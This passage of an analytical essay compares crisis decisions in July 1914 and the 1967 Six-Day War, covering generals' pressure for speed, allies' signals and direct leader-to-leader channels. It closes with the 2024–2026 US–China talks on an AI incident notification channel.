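On 30 July Moltke urged Conrad to mobilize against Russia at once. "Every hour of delay makes the situation worse," he warned, because Russia was gaining a head start. According to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, Moltke also told Conrad that enduring a European war was the last means of preserving Austria-Hungary.

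Berchtold saw the message the next morning and compared it with Bethmann's appeals for mediation. *July 31st, 1914* (2014), another entry on the same blog, gives his question as "Who runs the government: Moltke or Bethmann?" He decided to follow Moltke's message. Emperor Franz Joseph approved general mobilization shortly after noon.

Moltke was plainly undercutting his own government's diplomacy, but he may not have changed the outcome. Leaders in Vienna had been certain since the night of 29–30 July that they would have to fight Russia, and Franz Joseph had told Berchtold that the war against Serbia should go ahead as planned. Russia had also ordered general mobilization by the time Berchtold read Moltke's message. Austria-Hungary would probably have mobilized within a day or so anyway, though Moltke made it easier for Berchtold to ignore Bethmann.

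The rush also gained little time. Two days before the mobilization order, Conrad was insisting that every day was of far-reaching importance. Franz Joseph approved the order on 31 July, but mobilization against Russia did not begin until 4 August because of what the railway department had told Conrad.

### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

On 1 August the German ambassador in London reported that Grey would guarantee French neutrality. Grey had said something much vaguer, but the Kaiser was overjoyed. He called back Moltke, who was carrying the signed mobilization order, and told him to march the whole army east against Russia.

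In Peter Tsouras's account for HistoryNet, Moltke told the Kaiser that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. Moltke said the arrangements had taken a year of work, and without them the Kaiser would have "a disorganized mob of armed men" with no supplies. The Kaiser replied, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer."

The Kaiser insisted that the army stay out of Luxembourg for the moment. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, he then received a telegram from King George V explaining that there had been a misunderstanding, and told Moltke to do as he liked.

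The trains were hard to rearrange. By Tsouras's figures, each army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 280 trains. On a double track carrying 60 trains a day, one corps would fill the line for almost five days. The army had dozens of corps travelling on many lines, so turning some around would have put them in the way of others.

But General Hermann von Staab, who ran the general staff's railway department, argued in a 1925 book that he could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days. Moltke never asked him whether a change was possible. Staab learned of the exchange only after the war and took it as an insult to his department. According to Tsouras, the staff had prepared a plan for an eastern attack and practised rerouting trains every year.

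Staab's claim calls for some caution because he was defending his reputation and had years to work on a problem that Moltke faced without warning. Even if the trains had run successfully for ten days, the troops would have arrived without a well-prepared campaign. Still, even if Moltke was right that the whole army could not turn around that evening, he could have been wrong that nothing could change. Moving four armies would have left several to guard the French border, much as the elder Moltke had planned, and perhaps that was the "different answer" the Kaiser had in mind.

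The Kaiser could not tell which parts of the plan were fixed, because the man who told him it couldn't be changed was also in charge of it. Russian ministers had the same difficulty when their generals told them that partial mobilization would ruin a general one. Both rulers could still intervene, though. The Tsar cancelled general mobilization on 29 July against his generals' wishes, and the Kaiser held his troops back from Luxembourg.

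Tsouras suggests that a different answer from Moltke might have confined the war to the east. That seems doubtful, because France would have had to stay neutral while Germany attacked Russia, France's ally, and Britain had not promised French neutrality. Once the misunderstanding about a British offer became clear, the Kaiser stopped objecting to the attack in the west.

Trachtenberg considers it largely correct that Russia's general mobilization ended a political process that might have produced an agreement. But he argues that military measures had also started that process. Bethmann pressed Vienna to negotiate only when war looked close, so without the mobilizations he might have felt no need to. The same military preparations also gave his generals a reason to hurry.

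### The Israeli generals and Eshkol

Levi Eshkol was slower to act than his generals wanted. Sofer writes in *Eshkol's steel nerves* that when Egyptian troops first entered the Sinai in May 1967, Eshkol refused Rabin's request to call up the reserves and only raised the level of alert.

Rabin wrote in his memoirs that on 25 May Eshkol firmly rejected the army's pressure to attack. Surviving documents show instead that Rabin's senior officers and Allon, the minister, persuaded Eshkol that an Egyptian attack was a critical and immediate danger and that Israel had to strike first. Eshkol thought about calling an urgent cabinet meeting. But Eban, the foreign minister, was in Washington to ask Johnson for help, and Israel could hardly start a war before he had finished. The generals waited, though they were convinced that every hour increased the danger.

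Two days later, the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, reported in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* (1967) that the military was "pressing very hard" for permission to strike first and was probably threatening Eshkol with dire consequences if he refused. Israeli officials told Barbour that Egypt might bomb their airfields at any moment and that Israel would then have no effective way to respond. When he objected that American intelligence disagreed, they replied that the Americans were behind the times.

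Aryeh Levavi, the director general of the foreign ministry, then suggested that the United States secretly send a military officer to compare estimates with the Israeli army. He thought this might calm the generals enough to let diplomacy continue, and Barbour urged Washington to do it. Such an officer could have discussed the CIA's estimate that Israel could lose up to half its air force and still win.

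On 28 May the cabinet decided to keep waiting, and the generals' meeting with Eshkol that day started a serious crisis between the army and the government. A second meeting, this time with ministers present, was in the army's underground war room in Tel Aviv. Sofer's date for it, Friday 2 June, is more likely than the 3 June given by the journalist Mitch Ginsburg in *Revealed, the war before the Six Day War*, since 3 June was the Sabbath.

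Rabin told the ministers that Israel could lose many of its advantages and face a serious danger to its existence. The longer it waited, he said, the more likely Jordan, Iraq and Syria were to join the war. Hod, the air force commander, argued that Israel could not defend itself from inside its own borders and would have to attack the enemy's bombers. He said his pilots did not need even 24 more hours. General Ariel Sharon, who commanded a division in the south, complained that Israel had already lost its main deterrent, the Arab states' fear of it, by hesitating, and said that waiting any longer would be "a mistake of the first order".

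Peled, the quartermaster, kept asking what the government was waiting for. He said the army Nasser had sent to the border would need another year and a half to prepare for war. He thought its only advantage was the Israeli government's reluctance to attack.

The generals' arguments didn't fit together very well. Sharon and Peled told ministers that attacking was safe, since Sharon promised to destroy the Egyptian army and Peled described it as badly prepared. Rabin warned them that waiting threatened Israel's existence. Both claims could be true if the balance was changing very quickly, but an army that needed another year and a half to prepare was unlikely to become overwhelming in a week. Rabin's warning about other Arab states was the better argument, because another country could join Egypt's side overnight, as Jordan largely had on 30 May.

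Several ministers were unconvinced. Shapira asked how the army would protect the cities from bombing and said he was ready to fight but not "to commit suicide". Zerach Warhaftig, another minister, didn't want Israel to attack first.

Eshkol spoke after about two hours and did not seriously dispute the military claims. He reminded Sharon that the army owed its weapons to the diplomacy Sharon had mocked as "running around". He said Israel would have to rearm even after a victory and could not build its own aircraft engines quickly. He wanted to wait a few more days so that Israel would not lose the sympathy and supplies it would need. "A military victory will not put an end to the matter," he added, because the Arabs would still be there.

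### Did the generals force the decision?

Ginsburg finds no support in the record of the meeting for the claim that the Israeli army was close to a coup, though he thinks the record shows how far the army went to push Eshkol into war. The generals were rude and impatient, but they were asking the government for an order. Eshkol listened, refused to decide that morning, and waited for the head of Mossad to return from Washington.

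The generals greatly influenced what ministers believed. They supplied most of the intelligence, including the warning of 25 May that Rabin and Yariv later distanced themselves from. They could also say that delay endangered soldiers' lives, which made a cautious minister seem careless. Military pressure may have shortened the wait agreed on 28 May by as much as two weeks, though Jordan's pact with Egypt and the failure of the American convoy plan also pushed ministers towards war.

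Eshkol resisted the army's pressure to attack until he thought Israel could do so without losing American support, so "coerced" is too strong a word for what happened to the Israeli cabinet.

### Why reservists cannot wait for long

Israel also had an economic reason to hurry. Its army relied on civilian reservists, and Sofer writes that by 2 June about 35,000 of them had spent nearly three weeks in trenches in the south. Oil and consumer goods were short, and factories and businesses were collapsing. Peled told ministers that the country did not have "endless endurance". The blockade, rather than the call-up, probably caused part of the oil shortage.

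Israel had fewer than 3 million people and had called up 80,000 reservists. If about a quarter of the population were men of working age, the call-up took at least one in ten of those men from their jobs. Oren puts Israel's whole force, including conscripts and professional soldiers, at 250,000, which would be about one in three.

The immediate loss of output from a short wait is fairly small. If mobilization takes away a tenth of the workforce and output falls by the same proportion, three weeks of waiting cost about 0.6 per cent of a year's output. If it takes away a third, they cost about 2 per cent. A war could easily cost more. But the damage spreads when a factory has to close because its mechanics are in the army, or when a small business fails while its owner is away. At the higher rate, six months of waiting would cost about a sixth of a year's output even without those failures.

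Egypt was under much less strain. Israel thought Egypt had 100,000 troops in the Sinai, which was only about 0.3 per cent of the Egyptian population, and Egypt's standing army did not depend on taking so many people out of civilian jobs. Nasser could put pressure on Israel by leaving the troops there. Egypt could not have kept this up forever, but it could easily have outlasted Israel over a summer.

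Sending the reservists home would have saved money but left Israel exposed, because calling them back would have taken about a day and the Egyptian army was already on the border. Israel could have released some of them in rotation, but that would have weakened its defence.

The model of striking first from earlier shows how this can push a government towards war. Let c be the cost of continuing to wait, whether or not the enemy attacks. Waiting is now worth (1 − p)P + pS − c, so striking pays when

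p > (P − c − F) / (P − S)

With P at 100, F at 70 and S at 20, the threshold is 0.375 when c, the cost of waiting, is 0. It falls to 0.25 when c is 10 and to 0.125 when c is 20. Once c is above 30, the government will strike even if it does not fear an attack. A government with reservists in the field can therefore come to prefer a first strike just by waiting, even if the enemy becomes no more threatening, unless it finds a less costly way to wait.

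### How often delay did harm

In 1967 the generals' worst predictions about delay were wrong. Eleven days after they persuaded Eshkol that Israel had to strike at once, the Israeli air force destroyed Egypt's within three hours. The delay did leave Israel facing stronger enemies. Egypt had about 600 tanks in the Sinai in the first days of the crisis and more than 1,000 by early June, and Jordan had joined it. But the air strike depended mainly on the Egyptian air force keeping to its morning routine, which it did. Eshkol used the time to secure what he took for American consent.

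Israel won in 1967 despite waiting three weeks to attack, so the ministers who doubted the generals' deadlines were right to. But fewer Israelis might have died if it had attacked earlier, and a single leak during the wait could have ruined the plan.

The effects of delay are harder to judge in 1914 because no government waited long enough to test the generals' predictions. Russia ordered general mobilization first, only two days before France and Germany, and still suffered a crushing defeat in East Prussia within a month. France lost far more ground than Joffre had predicted it would from a day's delay, but mainly because the German army came through Belgium. Mobilizing a day earlier would probably not have stopped it.

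Austria-Hungary is perhaps the best example of a delay that mattered, since the Russians took much of Galicia in the first weeks of the war. But the delay had less to do with negotiations than with Conrad's decision to send a large part of his army against Serbia first.

In 1973 Israel called up its reserves too late, which left dangerously few forces on the Golan. This delay probably hurt Israel more than forgoing the air strike that Elazar wanted.

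## How the expected reactions of allies shaped the decisions

Conrad wanted to mobilize against Serbia the day after the murder at Sarajevo, and Israel's generals wanted to attack within days of the closing of the Straits of Tiran. In both cases the government first tried to find out what a stronger ally would do. Austria-Hungary had its answer within a week, but Israel spent nearly two weeks seeking one and never got a clear reply.

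### Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary

Germany first advised Austria-Hungary to be careful. Its ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, reported that he was warning the Austrians against hasty steps. The Kaiser wrote in the margin of the report, "Who authorized him to act that way?", and Tschirschky stopped giving the warnings.

On 5 July Count Alexander von Hoyos brought Berlin a letter from Emperor Franz Joseph. According to the Austrian ambassador's report, quoted by 1914-1918-online, the Kaiser gave the "blank cheque" of full support before consulting Bethmann, though he did not doubt Bethmann would agree. He also said Austria-Hungary must not delay.

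The historian Dominic Lieven calls Germany's promise of support the most decisive single moment in Europe's descent into war. Berchtold had earlier refused Conrad's demand for immediate mobilization, partly because he did not yet know whether Germany would back Austria-Hungary. When the ministers met in Vienna on 7 July, they knew that attacking Serbia could mean fighting Russia, and it is hard to believe they would have accepted that risk without Germany's support.

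Germany also had its own reasons for making the promise. In the earlier crises over Morocco, it could not be sure that Austria-Hungary would fight beside it. A war that began in the Balkans would remove that doubt.

The Kaiser set no limit on what Austria-Hungary could demand of Serbia, so he gave up most of his influence over the terms before anyone had written them. When Bethmann tried to restrain Vienna at the end of July, Austria-Hungary was already at war with Serbia and Moltke was urging it on.

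### French assurances to Russia

Berchtold delayed the ultimatum until the French president, Poincaré, had left St Petersburg, because he feared that Poincaré and the Tsar would be more likely to join a war if they could discuss the ultimatum in person. But the two men had heard rumours of an Austrian move and had already discussed it. During the visit of 21–23 July, their governments assured each other of support and agreed to oppose any Austrian measure against Serbia. Christopher Clark points out that they do not seem to have discussed which measures might be legitimate after the murder of an archduke.

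France's assurance was as open-ended as Germany's, but it covered resistance to another power's planned attack. It also seems to have emboldened Russia less than Germany's emboldened Austria-Hungary. On 24 July, the day after Poincaré left, Russia's ministers were still advising Serbia not to resist an invasion.

Serbia would probably have rejected parts of the ultimatum even if it had not expected Russian help, though some historians think this expectation was the reason. Vienna had written the demands so that Serbia would refuse them, and the Serbian government could hardly let Austrian officials investigate a plot that led back to the head of its military intelligence.

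### Would an earlier British declaration have stopped Germany?

From 23 July both sides pressed Grey to say what Britain would do. He refused, partly because the cabinet was divided and partly because he feared a firm promise would make France and Russia more willing to risk war.

His critics argue that German leaders would have accepted mediation if they had known earlier that Britain would fight. Bethmann's late appeals to Vienna followed a British warning, and on 1 August the Kaiser wanted to redirect his whole army because of a mistaken report that Britain might stay out. Both events show how much German leaders wanted Britain to stay neutral.

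Levy's ranking of German preferences can show how strong a warning Grey would have needed to give. As illustrative values, a local war against Serbia is worth 80 to German leaders, a continental war 60, a negotiated peace 50 and a world war 10. If r is the chance that Britain joins a continental war, and b is the chance that Russia abandons Serbia, then risking war is worth 80b + (1 − b)(60 − 50r). German leaders will risk it if that exceeds 50, the value of a negotiated peace.

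| Chance that Russia backs down (b) | German leaders take the risk if r is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.2 |

These numbers are invented, but they may help explain why timing mattered. Early in July, when German leaders thought Russia might well back down, they could have gambled even if they expected Britain to fight. By 29 July Russia was mobilizing, so a modest warning from London was enough to alarm Bethmann. Britain had told Berlin in December 1912 that it would probably not stay out of such a war, but German leaders still took the risk in July 1914.

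The table also connects Grey's fear with his critics' argument. If a British promise had made Russia less likely to back down, b would have fallen, which would also have made the gamble look worse to Berlin. But if Germany had gone ahead anyway, that same Russian firmness would have made a general war harder to avoid.

Grey's silence left France unsure of British support, which made it somewhat more careful about mobilizing. The uncertainty had no obvious effect on Russia, which ordered general mobilization without any promise from London. Grey's silence also allowed German leaders to keep hoping that Britain would stay neutral.

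In principle, Grey could have told Berlin that Britain would fight if Germany attacked France, and told Paris and St Petersburg that Britain would stay out if they attacked first. His cabinet would not have backed the warning to Berlin before Germany invaded Belgium, and he could hardly have bluffed with a divided cabinet. Even a believable warning would have had to persuade Bethmann before Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July, and Bethmann would then have had to persuade Vienna, where ministers had dismissed a purely diplomatic success as worthless. An earlier warning might have worked, but it was less likely to work, and harder for Grey to give, than his critics suggest.

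### Eban's journey

In May 1967 Israel was considering an attack, and the United States, its strongest friend, wanted it to wait. Johnson warned Eshkol on 17 May that he would accept no responsibility for the results of actions "on which we are not consulted". The next day Eshkol told the United States, Britain and France that Israel would not attack unless Egypt closed the straits. According to Oren, Eshkol expected American help in reopening the straits if Egypt closed them.

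Nasser then closed the straits, and Johnson asked Israel to do nothing for 48 hours. Israel had asked him for twenty warplanes, but Johnson approved a shipment of gas masks. Eshkol sent Eban to find out what the Western powers would do.

In Paris on 24 May, President Charles de Gaulle told Eban not to go to war. He wanted the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France to settle the crisis together. When Eban reminded him that France had supported free passage through the straits in 1957, he replied that 1967 was not 1957. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, was friendlier and said Britain would join other seafaring states in opening the straits. Raviv, who was Eban's aide on the trip, thought Wilson's sympathy was still "a far cry from action" (*Why Diplomacy Failed to Avert the Six Day War*, 2007).

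Eban reached the United States on 25 May with instructions to ask for a declaration that the United States would treat an attack on Israel as an attack on itself. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* (1967) reports that Eban had indicated he would not press the request.

The next day Johnson told Eban that he could do nothing without Congress. "I am not a king in this country," he said. He offered to work for an international fleet to open the straits and gave Eban a written statement that included the sentence "Israel will not be alone unless it decides to go alone." Johnson said this twice according to the State Department's official history, and three times according to Oren.

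Johnson's formula was a mild threat. He warned Israel that it would be alone if it struck first, but not that it would lose anything it already had. Allon and several other ministers were relieved that Johnson had not threatened to punish an attack. The formula also left out what the United States would do if Israel waited and Egypt struck. On 27 May Ambassador Barbour told the State Department that this question was the crux of the Israeli decision.

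Even so, the warning delayed an Israeli attack. Raviv remembers that when he and Eban landed on the evening of 27 May, the army was due to attack the next morning. Eban asked the cabinet to give Johnson time, and he later told Barbour that ministers had agreed to wait largely because of his report from Washington.

### The fleet that never sailed

The British had suggested that the maritime powers declare the straits open to all ships and then, if necessary, send a naval force through. In Oren's account, the plan was for a convoy, later nicknamed the Red Sea Regatta, of forty ships from forty countries. Johnson thought the convoy could be ready in about two weeks.

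The Dutch and the Canadians soon lost enthusiasm because they feared a clash with Egypt and the loss of Middle Eastern oil. Johnson considered acting alone, but the Pentagon objected that American ships would have to patrol the straits permanently, or be drawn into a war if Egypt fired on them. American officials told the Israelis little of this and kept reporting progress.

Eshkol mistakenly believed that Johnson had promised to open the straits by every means, and on 30 May 1967 he wrote to thank him. Johnson had an official tell the Israeli ambassador, Avraham Harman, that he could make no such commitment. Harman answered that the news would cause great bitterness and strengthen the case for acting alone.

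Jordan joined Egypt the day Eshkol wrote. Israeli intelligence then began to pick up hints that the United States had become less opposed to a first strike, although its official messages had not changed.

### Amit's visit to Washington

Eshkol had sent Meir Amit, the head of Mossad, to find out what the Americans really thought. Amit met Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, on 1 June and also saw Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence.

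The next day Helms reported Amit's views to Johnson in the CIA's *Memorandum for the President* (1967), declassified in March 2026. Amit expected his government to strike and thought Israel would win in three to four weeks, with about 4,000 military losses. He wanted the United States only to deliver weapons it had already agreed to supply, give diplomatic support and keep the Soviet Union out. In the attached record of his private talk with Helms, *Views of General Meir Amit, Head of the Israel Intelligence Service* (1967), he added that Israel could not wait longer than "a few days or a week". Helms warned Johnson that Israel's recall of Amit and Harman, together with Dayan's appointment, could be an "ominous portent".

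Johnson therefore had good warning of the attack three days before it came, but some officials in his government thought that Eshkol had committed himself to waiting two weeks. Harold Saunders of the White House staff, quoted in a note in the State Department's *Prewar Crisis, May 15–June 4, 1967*, later suspected that they had read too much into what an Israeli diplomat told them.

Amit reported to Eshkol early on 3 June that the United States would not open the straits by force but would not object if Israel acted. According to Oren, he was struck most by McNamara's lack of strong objection. Johnson's friends Abe Fortas and Arthur Krim told an Israeli diplomat that the president had given up hope of a diplomatic solution. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told his Israeli counterpart that if Israel had to act alone, "you will know how to act."

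Later that day, *Letter From President Johnson to Prime Minister Eshkol* (Johnson, 1967) repeated the president's formula of 26 May word for word. According to the editors' notes, Johnson changed the draft by telephone that afternoon. He removed an admission that he could not foresee what steps the United States might take, and promised "as effective American support as possible". He also strengthened a sentence saying that the United States should not move in isolation. He did not add a penalty for striking first, even after Helms's warning.

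### Red, yellow or green

Historians have argued since the war over whether Johnson gave Israel a red light or a green one. William Quandt, an American analyst who had worked in government, argued around the war's 25th anniversary that the light was yellow. An essay published by SPME, an association of academics, treats his answer as settling the question, but the history magazine Origins (2017) describes scholars as still divided.

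Those who think Washington signalled Israel not to attack can point to the letter of 3 June and to the American diplomats who kept urging peace across the region. Johnson also seems to have disliked the result. On 7 June, with Israel winning, he told his advisers that "we are going to wish the war had not happened." Those who think Washington signalled consent rely on Amit's report and the hints from Fortas and Goldberg. The editor of the State Department's history found no record of permission but thought Israel might well have concluded that Johnson would not be "unduly disturbed".

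Some Egyptians even believed that the Americans had taken part. Parker, in *The June War*, remembers an official in Cairo telling him on 6 June that Israel could not have done so much damage alone. Egypt's foreign minister later acknowledged that the charge was false.

Quandt's "yellow light" fits the evidence best, at least as a description of what Israel could reasonably infer. It is harder to know whether Johnson meant to send that signal. If he asked Fortas and Goldberg to speak as they did, he was quietly consenting, contrary to his letters. If they were only giving their own impressions, his policy had not changed, though he no longer had a way to make waiting attractive. A record of his instructions to them would help show which explanation is right.

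### When a patron's warning works

Washington's expected reaction delayed Israel's strike in 1967 and ruled one out in 1973, partly because by 1973 Israel expected to need American weapons within days. In 1967 France was its main supplier, and Helms understood from Amit that Israel already had what it needed. Amit did speak of American deliveries already arranged, so Edward Lanpher, who worked at the American embassy in Tel Aviv, was exaggerating when he recalled in an interview for ADST, a diplomatic oral history archive, that the United States supplied no arms before the war. The United States cut off arms shipments to both sides during the fighting, and Israel still won in six days.

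However, a state that needs a patron's arms doesn't always obey the patron. De Gaulle warned Israel as plainly as Johnson did, and Israel depended more on French weapons than on American ones. But de Gaulle offered only talks that would include the Soviet Union, which was supporting Egypt, whereas Johnson offered a fleet. Johnson's warning restrained Israeli ministers while they thought the fleet might sail, but it lost most of its effect within days of their learning that it would not.

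A patron also has to seem willing to impose a penalty, and Johnson's record made that difficult. Dennis Ross, a former American negotiator, told a Washington Institute meeting that Johnson, as Senate majority leader, had tried to talk President Eisenhower out of sanctions against Israel after the 1956 war.

Austria-Hungary needed Germany in 1914 far more than Israel needed the United States in 1967, because it could not hope to fight Russia alone. Bethmann could also offer Vienna an alternative, the halt in Belgrade. He might have forced Vienna to accept it by withdrawing the promise of support made on 5 July, but he would have risked losing the only great power Germany could count on as an ally in war.

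## Direct messages between leaders

While Bethmann pressed Vienna through his ambassador, the Kaiser and the Tsar telegraphed each other directly. They were cousins, wrote in English and signed as Willy and Nicky. Each could reach the other within hours, and neither wanted the blame for a European war, so their direct messages had a fair chance of working.

### The Kaiser and the Tsar

The two men exchanged ten telegrams in four days.

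| Sent | From | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July, 1:00 | Tsar | Begs the Kaiser to stop Austria-Hungary from going too far |
| 29 July, 1:45 | Kaiser | Says he is urging Austria-Hungary to reach an understanding with Russia |
| 29 July, 18:30 | Kaiser | Suggests that Russia stay a spectator, and warns that Russian military measures would endanger his mediation |
| 29 July, 20:20 | Tsar | Asks why the German ambassador's message was so much harsher, and proposes going to The Hague |
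| 30 July, 1:20 | Tsar | Explains that Russia decided on its military measures five days earlier |
| 30 July, afternoon | Kaiser | Says the decision between peace and war now rests on the Tsar alone |
| 31 July, afternoon | Kaiser | Says the Tsar can still save the peace by stopping his military measures |
| 31 July, afternoon | Tsar | Says that is technically impossible, but promises no provocative action while talks continue |
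| 1 August, afternoon | Tsar | Asks the Kaiser for the same promise |
| 1 August, late evening | Kaiser | Demands an immediate answer to Germany's ultimatum |

The Kaiser's and the Tsar's telegrams crossed three times, twice on 29 July and once on 31 July, so each man often wrote without having read the other's latest message. The German foreign ministry drafted much of what the Kaiser sent, and Bethmann had recommended writing to the Tsar partly because the telegram would make Russia look guilty if war came anyway.

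Even so, one telegram led the Tsar to call off general mobilization. On the evening of 29 July, General Dobrorolsky was at the central telegraph office in St Petersburg with the signed order, and the clerks were about to send it across the empire. The Tsar had just received the Kaiser's message of 18:30. He telephoned his generals to cancel the order, saying he would not be responsible for a monstrous slaughter. Around midnight the army ordered partial mobilization instead.

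The reprieve lasted about twenty hours. Sazonov and the generals did much to end it, but the telegrams had also given the Tsar little to set against their arguments. The Kaiser's tone was friendly, but he offered no concession. He had suggested the halt in Belgrade the day before, the one idea that might have given Russia a reason to wait, yet none of his telegrams to the Tsar described it. Meanwhile his ambassador had delivered Bethmann's warning that Germany would answer even a partial mobilization with its own, which, if true, meant the Tsar was gaining nothing by his restraint.

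The Tsar's attempt to be open with the Kaiser did harm. When he telegraphed that Russia had decided on its measures five days earlier, he probably meant the agreement in principle of 25 July. The Kaiser took it to mean that Russia was almost a week ahead of him. He wrote on the telegram that the Tsar had been mobilizing behind his back while asking for his help, and that he would now have to mobilize too.

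### The proposal to go to The Hague

The Tsar had called the 1899 peace conference that set up a court of arbitration at The Hague. In his telegram of 20:20 on 29 July, he wrote that it would be right to hand the Austro-Serbian dispute to "the Hague conference". Serbia had made a similar offer in its reply to the ultimatum.

The Kaiser never answered the proposal. Bethmann told the German ambassador that it was out of the question, and the German government left the telegram out of the documents it published in August 1914. Russia published the telegram early in 1915.

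Arbitration at The Hague was a reasonable idea. In 1904 Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea and killed fishermen, and an international commission of the kind created by the 1899 Hague conference settled the quarrel within months. But Britain and Russia both wanted a settlement. In 1914 Austria-Hungary had written its ultimatum so that Serbia would refuse it, and was already shelling Belgrade. Only a German threat to withdraw support could have brought Austria-Hungary to The Hague, and the Tsar was asking the Kaiser for that in one sentence at the end of a telegram.

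The last exchanges failed for a different reason. The Tsar could keep his promise that his mobilized army would take no provocative action, but the Kaiser could not promise the same because for Germany mobilizing meant attacking. The Kaiser's final telegram reached the Tsar hours after the German ambassador had handed Sazonov the declaration of war.

### The Washington–Moscow hotline in 1967

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when urgent messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each side had a written text to study and translate. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the war of June 1967, when Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about twenty messages between 5 and 10 June.

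Kosygin's first message reached Washington just before eight in the morning on 5 June, about six hours after the Israeli strike began. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and McNamara had to get it connected to the White House. Kosygin wrote that the great powers had a duty to stop the fighting and asked Johnson to use his influence on Israel. Johnson agreed that they had this duty and said he would support action in the UN Security Council.

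The American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier and had been told "Comrade Kosygin". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, later recalled hearing that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. The mistake did no damage, but it shows how little either side had practised.

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the *USS Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, and killed 34 of its crew. The US Navy sent carrier aircraft to help. Soviet ships were watching the fleet, and Egypt was already claiming that American pilots had joined the Israeli attack, so Moscow might easily have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and said the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied about an hour later that he had passed the message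 to Nasser.

The *Liberty* message was probably the hotline's most useful. It explained a single movement of aircraft that the Soviets could see and might misunderstand, and they could check the explanation by watching where the aircraft went. In 1914, the Tsar tried to explain the preparations of an entire army, and the Kaiser could not check what they were for.

Two days later, Israeli troops were still advancing in Syria although both governments had accepted a ceasefire. Kosygin wrote over the hotline that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", "including military". In the White House, Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure the word "military" was there. Johnson replied that Washington was pressing Israel and had received assurances. He also moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, knowing that Soviet ships would notice. The fighting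 stopped that day.

It is hard to say how much of this the hotline achieved. By 10 June Israel had taken most of what it wanted on the Golan, so it might have stopped without the threat, and American officials were separately pressing the Israeli ambassador. But the hotline let Johnson answer the threat within the hour. Without it, he might have seen Soviet forces preparing to move before he could tell Moscow what he was doing about Israel.

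The hotline linked the two patrons, but Eshkol and Nasser had no such link with each other. Kosygin could only ask Johnson to restrain Israel, and Johnson had learned over the previous two weeks how limited his influence was. Messages between the patrons may have prevented an attack in late May, when Johnson passed Israel's warning to Moscow and the Soviet ambassador woke Nasser, but those messages went through ordinary diplomatic channels. They could not have prevented the Israeli attack of 5 June in the same way, because a government planning a surprise attack would not announce it beforehand.

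Reassurance had no more effect in 1973. Golda Meir asked Washington to tell Egypt that Israel would not strike first, but fear of an Israeli strike was not Sadat's reason for attacking.

### From Geneva to the incident channel

The first official American and Chinese talks about a direct line for AI emergencies went badly. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had approved the talks in California in late 2023, and delegations met in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

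In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming officials to continue the talks, but that they showed little interest until spring 2026. By then Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed both governments because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue but did not formally set one up. At a meeting in September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that might threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue, held as part of the trade talks (Global Times'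 *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

After Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced on 25 and 26 September that they would continue the dialogue and set up an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts, which differ in two minor ways. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The next exchange will take place "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. A more serious problem, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, is that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain.

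### November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report of the speech, adds that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Bessent's wording suggests the channel was not yet working. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

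Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would extend the 2024 agreement beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander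 would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but again gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The two presidents talked about AI, and their governments may count that as the exchange, but accounts of the summit describe no separate session of the dialogue. By late November, neither government had announced that the channel was operating.

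### What the channel would need

The planned channel has an advantage over the 1967 hotline because it would link the two countries most likely to be in a standoff over AI projects. But it has a narrower purpose. It is meant for incidents, so it would most naturally carry messages like the one about the *Liberty*, explaining something the other side has seen or is about to see.

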